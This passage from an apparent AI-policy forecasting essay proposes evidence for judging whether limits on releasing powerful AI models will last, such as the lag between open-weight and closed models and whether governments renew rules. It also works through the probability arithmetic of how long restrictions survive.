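| Expiry dates in new rules | Common, and governments let the rules lapse | Rare, or governments renew the rules | None, or the ban ends only on proof of safety |

Some results would count heavily against one view:

- **Limits soon fade:** open-weight models fall more than two years behind, or the United States and China both enforce a ban on publishing the strongest ones.
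- **A moving limit lasts:** companies give every customer the full version of each new model at launch, and no government objects.
- **A ban on development lasts:** companies are still training stronger models at the end of 2028, and no major government has passed a law to stop them. A ban could come later, but the forecast would then depend on a political change that hadn't started.

The lag in months between open-weight and closed models can be misleading. If a ban froze both, the measured lag would grow by a month every month although neither had improved. It is safer to also check whether any open-weight model has matched a particular closed model's result, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardest network.

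The lag between the best models and those that run on a home computer is also worth tracking. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts it at a year or less. If it hasn't grown by 2028, neither account checks nor the need for expensive hardware will be keeping a given level of capability from the public for long.

Scorers should count a threshold as changed only when the ability that triggers a restriction changes. If a company keeps its threshold but accepts weaker safeguards, scorers should record that separately as a different kind of loosening.

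The check on withheld models needs information that companies don't currently publish. Outsiders can see whether ordinary customers are allowed to use a Mythos-class model to build attacks, but they can't count models that a company never announced. A dated list of withheld models, kept by an auditor if not made public, would make it possible to count them.

Lambert's forecast on open weights, that the US government would ban or delay the strongest models, can be checked in January 2027. If the government has done neither by then, that will be modest evidence that such bans are harder to pass than people close to the subject think.

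A temporary rule's expiry date is weak evidence of how long the rule will last, because governments can renew it every year for decades. The vote on renewal is better evidence.

Checking only whether a restriction is still in force in 2028 would tell us very little about whether it will last for decades. A restriction with a 3.4% chance of ending each year has about a 50% chance of lasting 20 years, while one with a 10% yearly chance of ending has about a 12% chance. But their chances of surviving the first two years are 93% and 81%, so survival to 2028 would favor the lower rate by only 1.15 to one (0.93/0.81). It would take about 16 years of survival to reach three to one.

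Researchers can get stronger evidence by following many restrictions at once, as Farmer and Lafond did when they combined many short cost records. If ten independent restrictions all survived for two years, the evidence would favor the lower rate by about four to one, the same as if one restriction survived for 20 years. Each restriction that ended would favor the higher rate by about three to one.

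The restrictions would have to come from different governments and companies, because a single president or chief executive could end several on the same day. This method also assumes that a restriction's chance of ending stays the same as it ages. Researchers can't test that assumption with two years of data on new restrictions, so they also need data on old ones, such as the controls on computer exports.
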